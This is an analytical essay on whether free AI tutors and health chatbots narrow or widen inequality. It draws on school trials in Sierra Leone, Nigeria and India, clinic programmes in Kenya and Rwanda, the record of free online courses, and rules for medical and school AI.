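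An open-weight model that runs on the device needs no internet connection, which would have helped in Sierra Leone. However, the model has to fit in the device's memory, which has risen sharply in price, and models small enough for a cheap phone are usually the weakest in African languages. A laptop shared by a school or clinic is more realistic. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* similarly recommends that developing countries use cheap "small AI" that does one task and suits local languages.

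Patients and pupils don't always need a device of their own. In Kenya only the clinical officer needed a computer, and in Sierra Leone two pupils shared each device. For some years, the poorest people may be able to use AI only through a health worker or teacher, and GSMA's figures on phone prices strengthen the case for starting with those workers.

### How everyone can gain while the gap grows

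The Sierra Leone trial gives the clearest example of people with the same access gaining different amounts. Google found that for each SD by which a pupil's starting score was higher, the effect of Gemini was 0.195 SD larger (95 per cent confidence interval 0.074 to 0.315). With the average effect of 0.258 SD, that gives

expected gain = 0.258 + 0.195 × (starting score in SDs above the average)

Suppose that the average score is 500 and the SD is 100. One pupil starts at 600 and the other at 400.

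| | Start | Expected gain | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger pupil | 600 | 45 | 645 |
| Weaker pupil | 400 | 6 | 406 |
| Gap | 200 | | 239 |

Both pupils are better off than in ordinary lessons, but the gap between them has grown by 39 points (confidence interval 15 to 63). If the formula held for every pupil, those who started more than 1.3 SD below average, about one in eleven, would gain nothing or fall slightly behind. The data can't establish this, because the pattern may not be a straight line among the weakest pupils.

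Part of the pattern may come from age, since the whole gain was in grade 8, where pupils presumably started with higher scores. But De Simone and colleagues found the same pattern among pupils in the same school year in Nigeria, where those with better earlier results gained more from Copilot. Girls also gained more than boys, so a tool can widen the gap between stronger and weaker pupils while narrowing the gap between girls and boys.

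Google acknowledges that new educational technology often widens gaps, and suspects that weaker pupils were held back by low motivation, weak reading and little practice with digital tools. It does not expect more accurate or more personal AI to solve this by itself. The trial didn't test these explanations, but they are plausible for a tool that teaches through written questions. A pupil who reads slowly spends more of the lesson working out what Gemini's questions mean and less on mathematics.

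In the Taiwanese trial, by contrast, beginners in Python gained more from a personalised order of problems than pupils who had programmed before, who did just as well with the fixed order, according to The Hechinger Report. This makes sense, since beginners can't choose the next problem for themselves and experienced pupils don't need it chosen for them. Pupils from less elite schools also appeared to gain more. However, these results concern only the order of the problems, not the AI tutor itself. Many of the volunteers also had highly educated parents, so the beginners among them may have little in common with pupils who are behind at school.

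In Maryland, the estimated fall in grades was more than twice as large for first-generation students, whose parents did not go to university, as for other students. Liu and colleagues found few other clear differences in the effects between groups. Students with weaker school records generally used the assistant more than those with the best records, and Hispanic students used it more than white students, so use was not concentrated among advantaged students. Bartanen argues that low use makes the average effect hard to believe. If so, the difference between first-generation and other students is no more reliable. At most, it is a reason to check results for first-generation students in the next trial.

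Together these results suggest that a tool widens gaps when it requires skills that weaker users lack, such as reading well, asking a good question or spotting a wrong answer. Walker and colleagues describe a study in which students learned most from AI when they were already good at writing prompts and checking the output. A tool is more likely to narrow gaps when it supplies a skill that stronger users already have. Tutor CoPilot did this for the lowest-rated tutors by giving them a good next question, ready to send.

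Schools can also narrow a gap by choosing who gets the tool. If only the weaker pupil in the example had used Gemini, that pupil's 6-point gain would have narrowed the gap from 200 points to 194. But the stronger pupil would have missed a gain of 45 points, and few parents would call that fair. The school would do better to find a tool, or a way of using one, that gives the weaker pupil a gain of more than 6 points.

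### The precedent of free online courses

Leading universities began putting whole courses online for free in about 2012, and their supporters made promises much like Khan's. In 2013 Ezekiel Emanuel reported a survey of nearly 35,000 people who had taken the University of Pennsylvania's free courses. More than four in five already had a degree. In Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, almost 80 per cent of those taking the courses came from the richest and best-educated 6 per cent of the population.

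John Hansen and Justin Reich studied 68 courses from Harvard and MIT in 2015 and found that American participants lived in richer and better-educated neighbourhoods than the average American. More advantaged participants were also more likely to finish. In 2019, Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente reported that completion rates had not improved in six years and that nearly all the growth had been in the world's most affluent countries.

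The courses were free, so price didn't keep most people away. To finish one, a student needed weeks of spare time, usually good English, enough earlier schooling to follow the lectures, and the habit of studying alone. Learning a whole subject from an AI tutor requires much the same, and the low use of optional tutors in American schools seems to fit this pattern. The courses are a weaker precedent for asking a chatbot a single question about a child's cough, which takes a minute and can get an answer in simple words. KFF's American poll found that poorer people do use AI this way, some of them because they can't afford to see a provider.

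### People with no tutor or doctor

The best argument that free AI will reduce inequality is that people with the worst alternatives have the most to gain. A chatbot could help a girl in a class of sixty, who may have nobody to ask why her answer is wrong, more than a girl whose parents already pay for a tutor. Similarly, a family without a doctor nearby has more to gain than a family with one.

The trials give this some support. Effects were larger in Sierra Leone and Nigeria, where the alternatives were weaker, than in Tennessee, though hours of use explain much of the difference. AI could therefore help poor countries catch up with rich ones while widening the gaps between pupils in their classrooms. Google's trial is consistent with both effects, since the average pupil gained a lot and the strongest pupils gained most.

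But those pupils had tablets and a monitor to keep them charged. A nearby school without them would have fallen behind, even if its pupils had a lot to gain. In healthcare, many of the people with no doctor also have no internet, and getting online would give them both web search and a chatbot. In the Oxford trial, people who could search the web did as well as those with an LLM, so for a newly connected family, internet access alone may bring much of the benefit that forecasters attribute to AI.

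In a November 2026 review, Walker and colleagues found little new evidence on whether AI reduces or reinforces inequality in education. They say researchers still need to find out which students benefit most from which tools, and whether the better tools are going to schools that are already better off.

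## What schools and health services need besides good advice

Suppose a 50-year-old market trader in Nairobi tells a free chatbot that she is always thirsty and gets up several times a night to urinate. It replies that she may have diabetes and should have a blood test soon. This is good advice, but it won't lower her blood sugar unless several other things happen.

### From advice to treatment

A finger-prick test takes about a minute, but a clinic needs a working meter and test strips, and somebody has to pay for them. Agweyu and colleagues report that even in the Kenyan trial, where clinics had staff and records systems, clinical officers tested fewer than 6 per cent of the adults who counted as at risk of type 2 diabetes, with or without AI. About half of all the adults counted as at risk, and many of those probably felt well, so the trader would have a better chance of being tested than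 they did.

If the test is positive, she will probably need metformin, a cheap generic drug. About three-quarters of the patients diagnosed with diabetes in the trial started treatment, again with little difference between the groups. The chatbot could help here, because metformin often upsets the stomach at first, and a patient who knows that this usually passes may be less likely to stop taking it. If she needs insulin instead, she also needs needles, somewhere cool to store it and a pharmacy that keeps it in stock.

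She then needs years of check-ups, including eye, foot and kidney examinations. In a 2020 study, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google looked at 11 Thai clinics that were using AI to detect diabetic damage in photographs of patients' eyes. The system rejected 21 per cent of 1,838 photographs as too poor to read, often because the room was badly lit. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, and some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because of the journey.

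Finally, she has to keep paying for treatment. If she earns $100 a month and spends $8 on drugs, tests and bus fares, diabetes takes 8 per cent of her income. In rich countries, an insurer may pay but insist on approving the treatment first. *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents* (Landi, 2026) describes AI agents that handle referrals and these approvals using the same websites and records systems as office staff. OpenAI announced the agents in November 2026 in *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*. They may shorten an American patient's wait, but they can't help someone who has no insurer and no specialist to be referred to.

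The value of good advice depends on these later steps. Suppose that 100 people have diabetes, and that better AI raises the number who get the right advice from 70 to 95. If half of those people get a test, three-quarters of those tested start treatment and 60 per cent of those keep it up, the number in lasting treatment rises by

25 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.6 ≈ 6

If each of the three later steps worked for 90 per cent of people, the same improvement in advice would help about 18.

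### Deaths among people who reached care

In 2018, Kruk and colleagues estimated that good healthcare could prevent 8.6 million deaths a year in 137 poorer countries. About 5 million of these deaths were among people who had used health services and 3.6 million among people who had not, which seems to favour investing in better decisions.

However, Kruk and colleagues made their estimate by comparing the death rate among people with each condition to the rate in rich countries with strong health systems, not by counting bad decisions. Their total therefore includes patients who died because a clinic had run out of insulin, as well as those whose clinician missed the diagnosis. Nobody knows how many of the 5 million died because of a wrong decision that an AI could have corrected.

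Diabetes care falls short at every stage. In 2019, Manne-Goehler and colleagues analysed surveys from 28 low- and middle-income countries and found that 77 per cent of people with diabetes had not been tested or diagnosed, were not being treated, or did not have it under control. Many had never been tested. An AI that prompted more clinicians to test would help close this gap, but only where they could act on the prompt.

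Advice is most useful when the clinic already has what it needs to follow it. The officer who deleted metronidazole from a child's prescription in Kenya needed no new equipment and saved the mother money. Almost any clinic can act on advice to stop an unnecessary drug, but the value of starting lifelong treatment depends on the care that follows.

### More patients or fewer?

AI could reduce demand on clinics by helping people treat colds at home, or increase it by telling people like the trader to get tested. Some American users told Gallup they had skipped a visit because of AI's advice, while in Sichuan, offering a chatbot led to more diagnostic tests.

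Finding more illness creates more work. Testing every adult at risk in the Kenyan trial would have taken about 18 times as many diabetes tests as were done. If a district found 1,000 new patients this way and each needed four visits a year, 11-minute visits would add about 730 hours of work a year, roughly two-fifths of a clinical officer's time. The district might save money later by preventing strokes and kidney failure, but it has to employ the officer now, or everyone will wait longer to be seen.

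A clinic could therefore do more good with the same number of patients if fewer had colds and more had diabetes. No trial has yet measured whether free AI advice changes the mix of patients in this way across a district.

### The same software, with someone in charge

Schools have a similar problem, because even a capable AI tutor needs someone to schedule time for students to use it. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026), in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, tested how much this matters in government boarding schools in Uttar Pradesh, India. Students used Khan Academy's ordinary practice platform, with no LLM tutor.

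The schools had been using it since 2022, with little success. They had tablets, teachers got training and technical help over WhatsApp, and the best schools received awards. Yet only 44 per cent of the 27,309 registered pupils logged on at least once in the 2023–24 school year. Setting up accounts took time, the internet and electricity sometimes failed, and teachers had other programmes to run and little evidence that this one worked.

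The researchers randomly chose 28 of 83 schools to get a part-time "lab-in-charge", whose only job was to make sure pupils in grades 6 to 8 used the software. This person ran two fixed sessions a week for each class, chose exercises to match what the teacher had just taught, stopped pupils from playing games and followed up on faulty connections. For about six weeks, pupils reviewed material from earlier grades. Those who practised every week could win certificates, medals and earphones. The other 55 schools kept the software but had to organise its use themselves.

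The headline result is that, after 31 weeks, pupils in schools with a lab-in-charge scored 0.44 SD higher in mathematics than the others. Khan cites a similar figure, 0.45, when he compares India with Tennessee. But the 0.44 figure leaves out six schools where pupils seemed to have cheated on the first test, including four of the five chosen schools that had dropped out for lack of devices, internet access or support. With all of those schools included, the effect was 0.33 SD (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 0.11 to 0.54). The lower figure is the better guide for a government, because some of its schools would also be unable to take part.

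There are other reasons for caution. More than 40% of registered pupils missed the final test, though the share was similar in both groups. One of the three researchers works for Khan Academy, but an independent agency wrote the tests and outside staff supervised them. The extra attention may also have encouraged pupils.

Even so, 0.33 SD is about the effect of human tutoring, and it cost about $14 per pupil. That works out at

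$14 ÷ 0.33 × 0.1 ≈ $4 for each 0.1 SD

The platform was free, and 61 per cent of the money went on the lab-in-charges' pay and training. A country with higher wages would pay much more.

With all the schools included, pupils with a lab-in-charge used the platform for about 17 more hours than the others and gained roughly 0.019 SD per extra hour. That is close to the hourly gain in the Sierra Leone and Nigeria trials, which did use LLMs. It is also four times the hourly gain that Eames and colleagues estimated for Khan Academy in the United States, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the size of the gain. The supervisors may have made each hour more productive, and the lessons that practice replaced may have been weak. About two-fifths of the extra practice was outside school hours, which gave pupils more time on mathematics overall.

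The trial in Tennessee tested the software and its AI tutor, since pupils in both groups had supervised remedial sessions. The experiment in India tested the supervision instead, by giving both groups the software. The larger effect in India suggests that a school with no organised practice should arrange some before it pays for a better tutor. Pupils at all levels in India gained, with no significant difference between the strongest and weakest, unlike in Sierra Leone.

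Putting software on the timetable isn't enough. Oreopoulos and colleagues cite a Brazilian trial in which Khan Academy replaced one lesson a week and had no effect, and an earlier Indian programme that harmed learning when it took pupils out of ordinary lessons. Coaching teachers may not be enough either. In the US school district of Arlington, it produced no overall gain, according to the Overdeck Family Foundation, though pupils who practised for at least 50 minutes a week were more likely to benefit. When supervisors' presence was cut back in Mindspark, another Indian programme, use fell by about half and took months of close monitoring to recover.

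The teacher's role also changes. Someone still has to decide which topic comes next, notice when a pupil is guessing and reteach what pupils can't learn from the exercises. Oreopoulos and colleagues think that AI tutors could add to the gains from well-supervised practice, but did not test this.

### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia has gone further than most countries in putting AI into schools. Its programme, AI Leap, promised AI tools and training to about 20,000 pupils and 3,000 teachers from September 2025. By June 2026 nearly 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11 had free access to ChatGPT, according to PCWPlus' *Ingyenes ChatGPT hozzáférést biztosít húszezer diáknak Észtország*, which cites *The Wall Street Journal*. Upper secondary schools have piloted a version that asks pupils questions (Fàbregas Gomis, 2026, *Un ChatGPT que fa preguntes*). In September 2026, Õpetajate Leht reported that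 the programme was expanding to vocational schools (*Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi*).

Estonia therefore delivered access roughly as promised. It also seems to have persuaded teachers to use AI. In early 2024, 90 per cent of upper secondary pupils had used AI for learning, but ten months later 47 per cent of teachers had never used it for work, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026). By spring 2026, 95 per cent of the nearly 800 teachers in a survey of the programme had used AI. Teachers who join such a programme and answer its survey are probably keener on AI than most.

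OpenAI, which supplies ChatGPT to the programme, published more figures in November. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of its report, says that teachers estimated they saved an average of 1.8 hours a week. However, the 182 people who rated ITI, the programme's learning app for pupils, gave it an average of 3.07 out of 5. The share who would advise against it was 27.5 percentage points higher than the share who would recommend it.

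The report contains no measurements of learning. OpenAI warns that accounts, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning. It also advises governments to commission independent evaluations that suppliers can't block, which is good advice and more convincing because it comes from a supplier.

Access also varied between schools. *Tehisaru* (Õpetajate Leht, 2026), based on interviews with 22 pupils and 11 teachers at five upper secondary schools, found that people at some schools didn't know how to create an account. Estonia is one of Europe's most digitally advanced countries, so poorer countries should budget for this problem too.

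### Clinics in Rwanda, schools in El Salvador

In January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced Horizon 1000, a programme to bring AI to clinics. Bill Gates hoped it would make care "twice as efficient", according to Health Policy Watch's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (2026). Ground News' *Rwanda to test AI-powered technology in clinics* reports that the first phase was to cover more than 50 clinics in Rwanda. The tools would help with triage, symptoms and notes, and leave decisions to health workers, according to Africa Briefing's *Rwanda to pilot AI healthcare in clinics*.

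When Gates visited the country in July, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) still described the programme's plans and gave neither a number of working clinics nor any results. The programme has until 2028, so this isn't a failure, but it doesn't yet provide evidence for Gates's forecast.

Rwanda has some of what the programme will need. Electronic records link community health workers, health centres and hospitals, so a hospital can see what a village health worker found. Yvan Butera, a health minister, told a conference in September that maternal deaths had fallen by 30 per cent in two years, partly because of technology, allAfrica reported. There is no comparison group to show how much of the fall is due to the records, but they would help a clinic see what an AI had advised when a patient was treated elsewhere.

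Adegoke (2026) notes in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa* that the program launched about a year after the United States shut down USAID, its foreign aid agency. Cheap advice can't replace the drugs and salaries that USAID paid for. Rutunda and colleagues found that LLMs answered Rwandan health workers' questions for less than 1/500 of the cost of clinicians' answers, but they caution that better answers may not lead to healthier patients if health workers don't follow them.

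In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI and the government of El Salvador agreed to bring xAI's chatbot, Grok, to more than a million pupils in over 5,000 state schools within two years. They announced targets for how many pupils and schools Grok would reach, but none for how much pupils would learn. El Salvador could have set learning targets too, because a trial there by Büchel and colleagues had already found that extra lessons with learning software worked better than extra lessons with a teacher.

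The largest services in China and India mostly publish usage figures. Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment app Alipay, said in December 2025 that its health chatbot, Afu, had 15 million monthly users, more than half of them in smaller cities. India's government telemedicine service, eSanjeevani, has handled hundreds of millions of consultations, but doctors give the advice and software only assists them. The evidence for Indian school programmes is better. Oreopoulos and colleagues cite a randomised evaluation in Andhra Pradesh that found a gain of 0.43 standard deviations from adaptive software combined with field staff who supported schools.

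| Programme | Promised or reported reach | Published evidence on results |
|---|---|---|
| AI Leap, Estonia | Nearly 20,000 pupils with access | Surveys and interviews, but no learning results |
| Grok, El Salvador | Over a million pupils promised | Targets only |
| Horizon 1000, Africa | 1,000 clinics promised by 2028 | Targets only |
| Afu, China | 15 million monthly users | Usage counts |
| Adaptive software, Andhra Pradesh | State schools with field staff | Randomised evaluation |

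The only programme here with a randomised evaluation uses an older kind of software. Mark Suzman writes in the Gates Foundation's *Principles guiding our work with AI* (2026) that progress requires data systems that show who is being reached and who is not. Such systems would improve on usage counts, but a government would also need a comparison group to learn whether the people reached were better off.

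### When advice becomes a medical device

If the chatbot told the trader to start taking metformin, it would be doing part of a doctor's job. In the United States, whether the law treats such software as a medical device depends largely on what its maker says it is for and who uses it. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals, provided they can check the reasons for its advice and don't have to rely on it. The exemption doesn't cover software that gives a diagnosis to a patient. Chatbot companies generally stay outside the rules by saying their products provide information. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, for example, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

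European law also starts from the maker's stated purpose, but it is stricter about software for clinicians. An outside body normally has to assess software before a company can sell it to inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment. In both places, two products could give the trader identical advice and face different rules because their makers describe them differently.

Liability is clearer when a professional is involved. A clinical officer who follows a bad suggestion from an AI has made the decision herself, so a patient would usually complain about her or the clinic. This gives her a reason to check the AI's advice, but also to ignore it when it is right. A patient who follows the advice without seeing a professional has only the company to sue. American courts have not settled when a chatbot's words count as a defective product. A new EU directive explicitly treats software as a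 product, and covers products sold after 9 December 2026.

Utah has gone further and allowed an AI to renew prescriptions. In a trial that began in January 2026, software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs for $4, without a doctor approving each renewal. The trial excludes addictive painkillers, drugs for attention disorders and injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, and the company has insurance against the AI's mistakes.

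Renewal is a sensible place to begin, because a doctor has already chosen the drug. But if the reviewers found no dangerous error in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent. Doctronic reports that its AI agreed with doctors on treatment in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent-care cases, but choosing treatment in urgent care is a different task from renewing a prescription. A patient on metformin whose kidneys are failing needs a blood test before a renewal, and the software can't order a necessary change if its data don't show the problem. China's 2022 rules on online healthcare, by contrast, forbid AI from generating prescriptions automatically.

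### What pupils may use

Rules for schools mostly concern age and purpose. UNESCO recommended in 2023 that children under 13 not use AI chatbots independently, and OpenAI sets the same minimum age for ChatGPT. China's education ministry said in 2025 that primary school pupils should not use open-ended AI tools on their own. These limits would stop a ten-year-old from having a private AI tutor at home, which the phrase "every student on the planet" seems to imply. A teacher could still use AI with the class.

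The EU's AI Act classes software that marks pupils' work or decides admissions as high-risk. Such software must meet requirements on accuracy and human oversight once those provisions apply. A chatbot that only explains fractions faces much lighter rules, even though a pupil may spend far more time with it.

Schools have less control over homework. OpenAI's November report cites a survey of 5,000 pupils aged 13 to 19 in ten European countries. Of these pupils, 79 per cent had used AI for homework or assignments, but only 47 per cent said they had received guidance on how to use it. Ivo Visak, who runs AI Leap, told Õpetajate Leht that younger pupils in Estonia already use AI on a massive scale, although the programme has not yet reached their schools.
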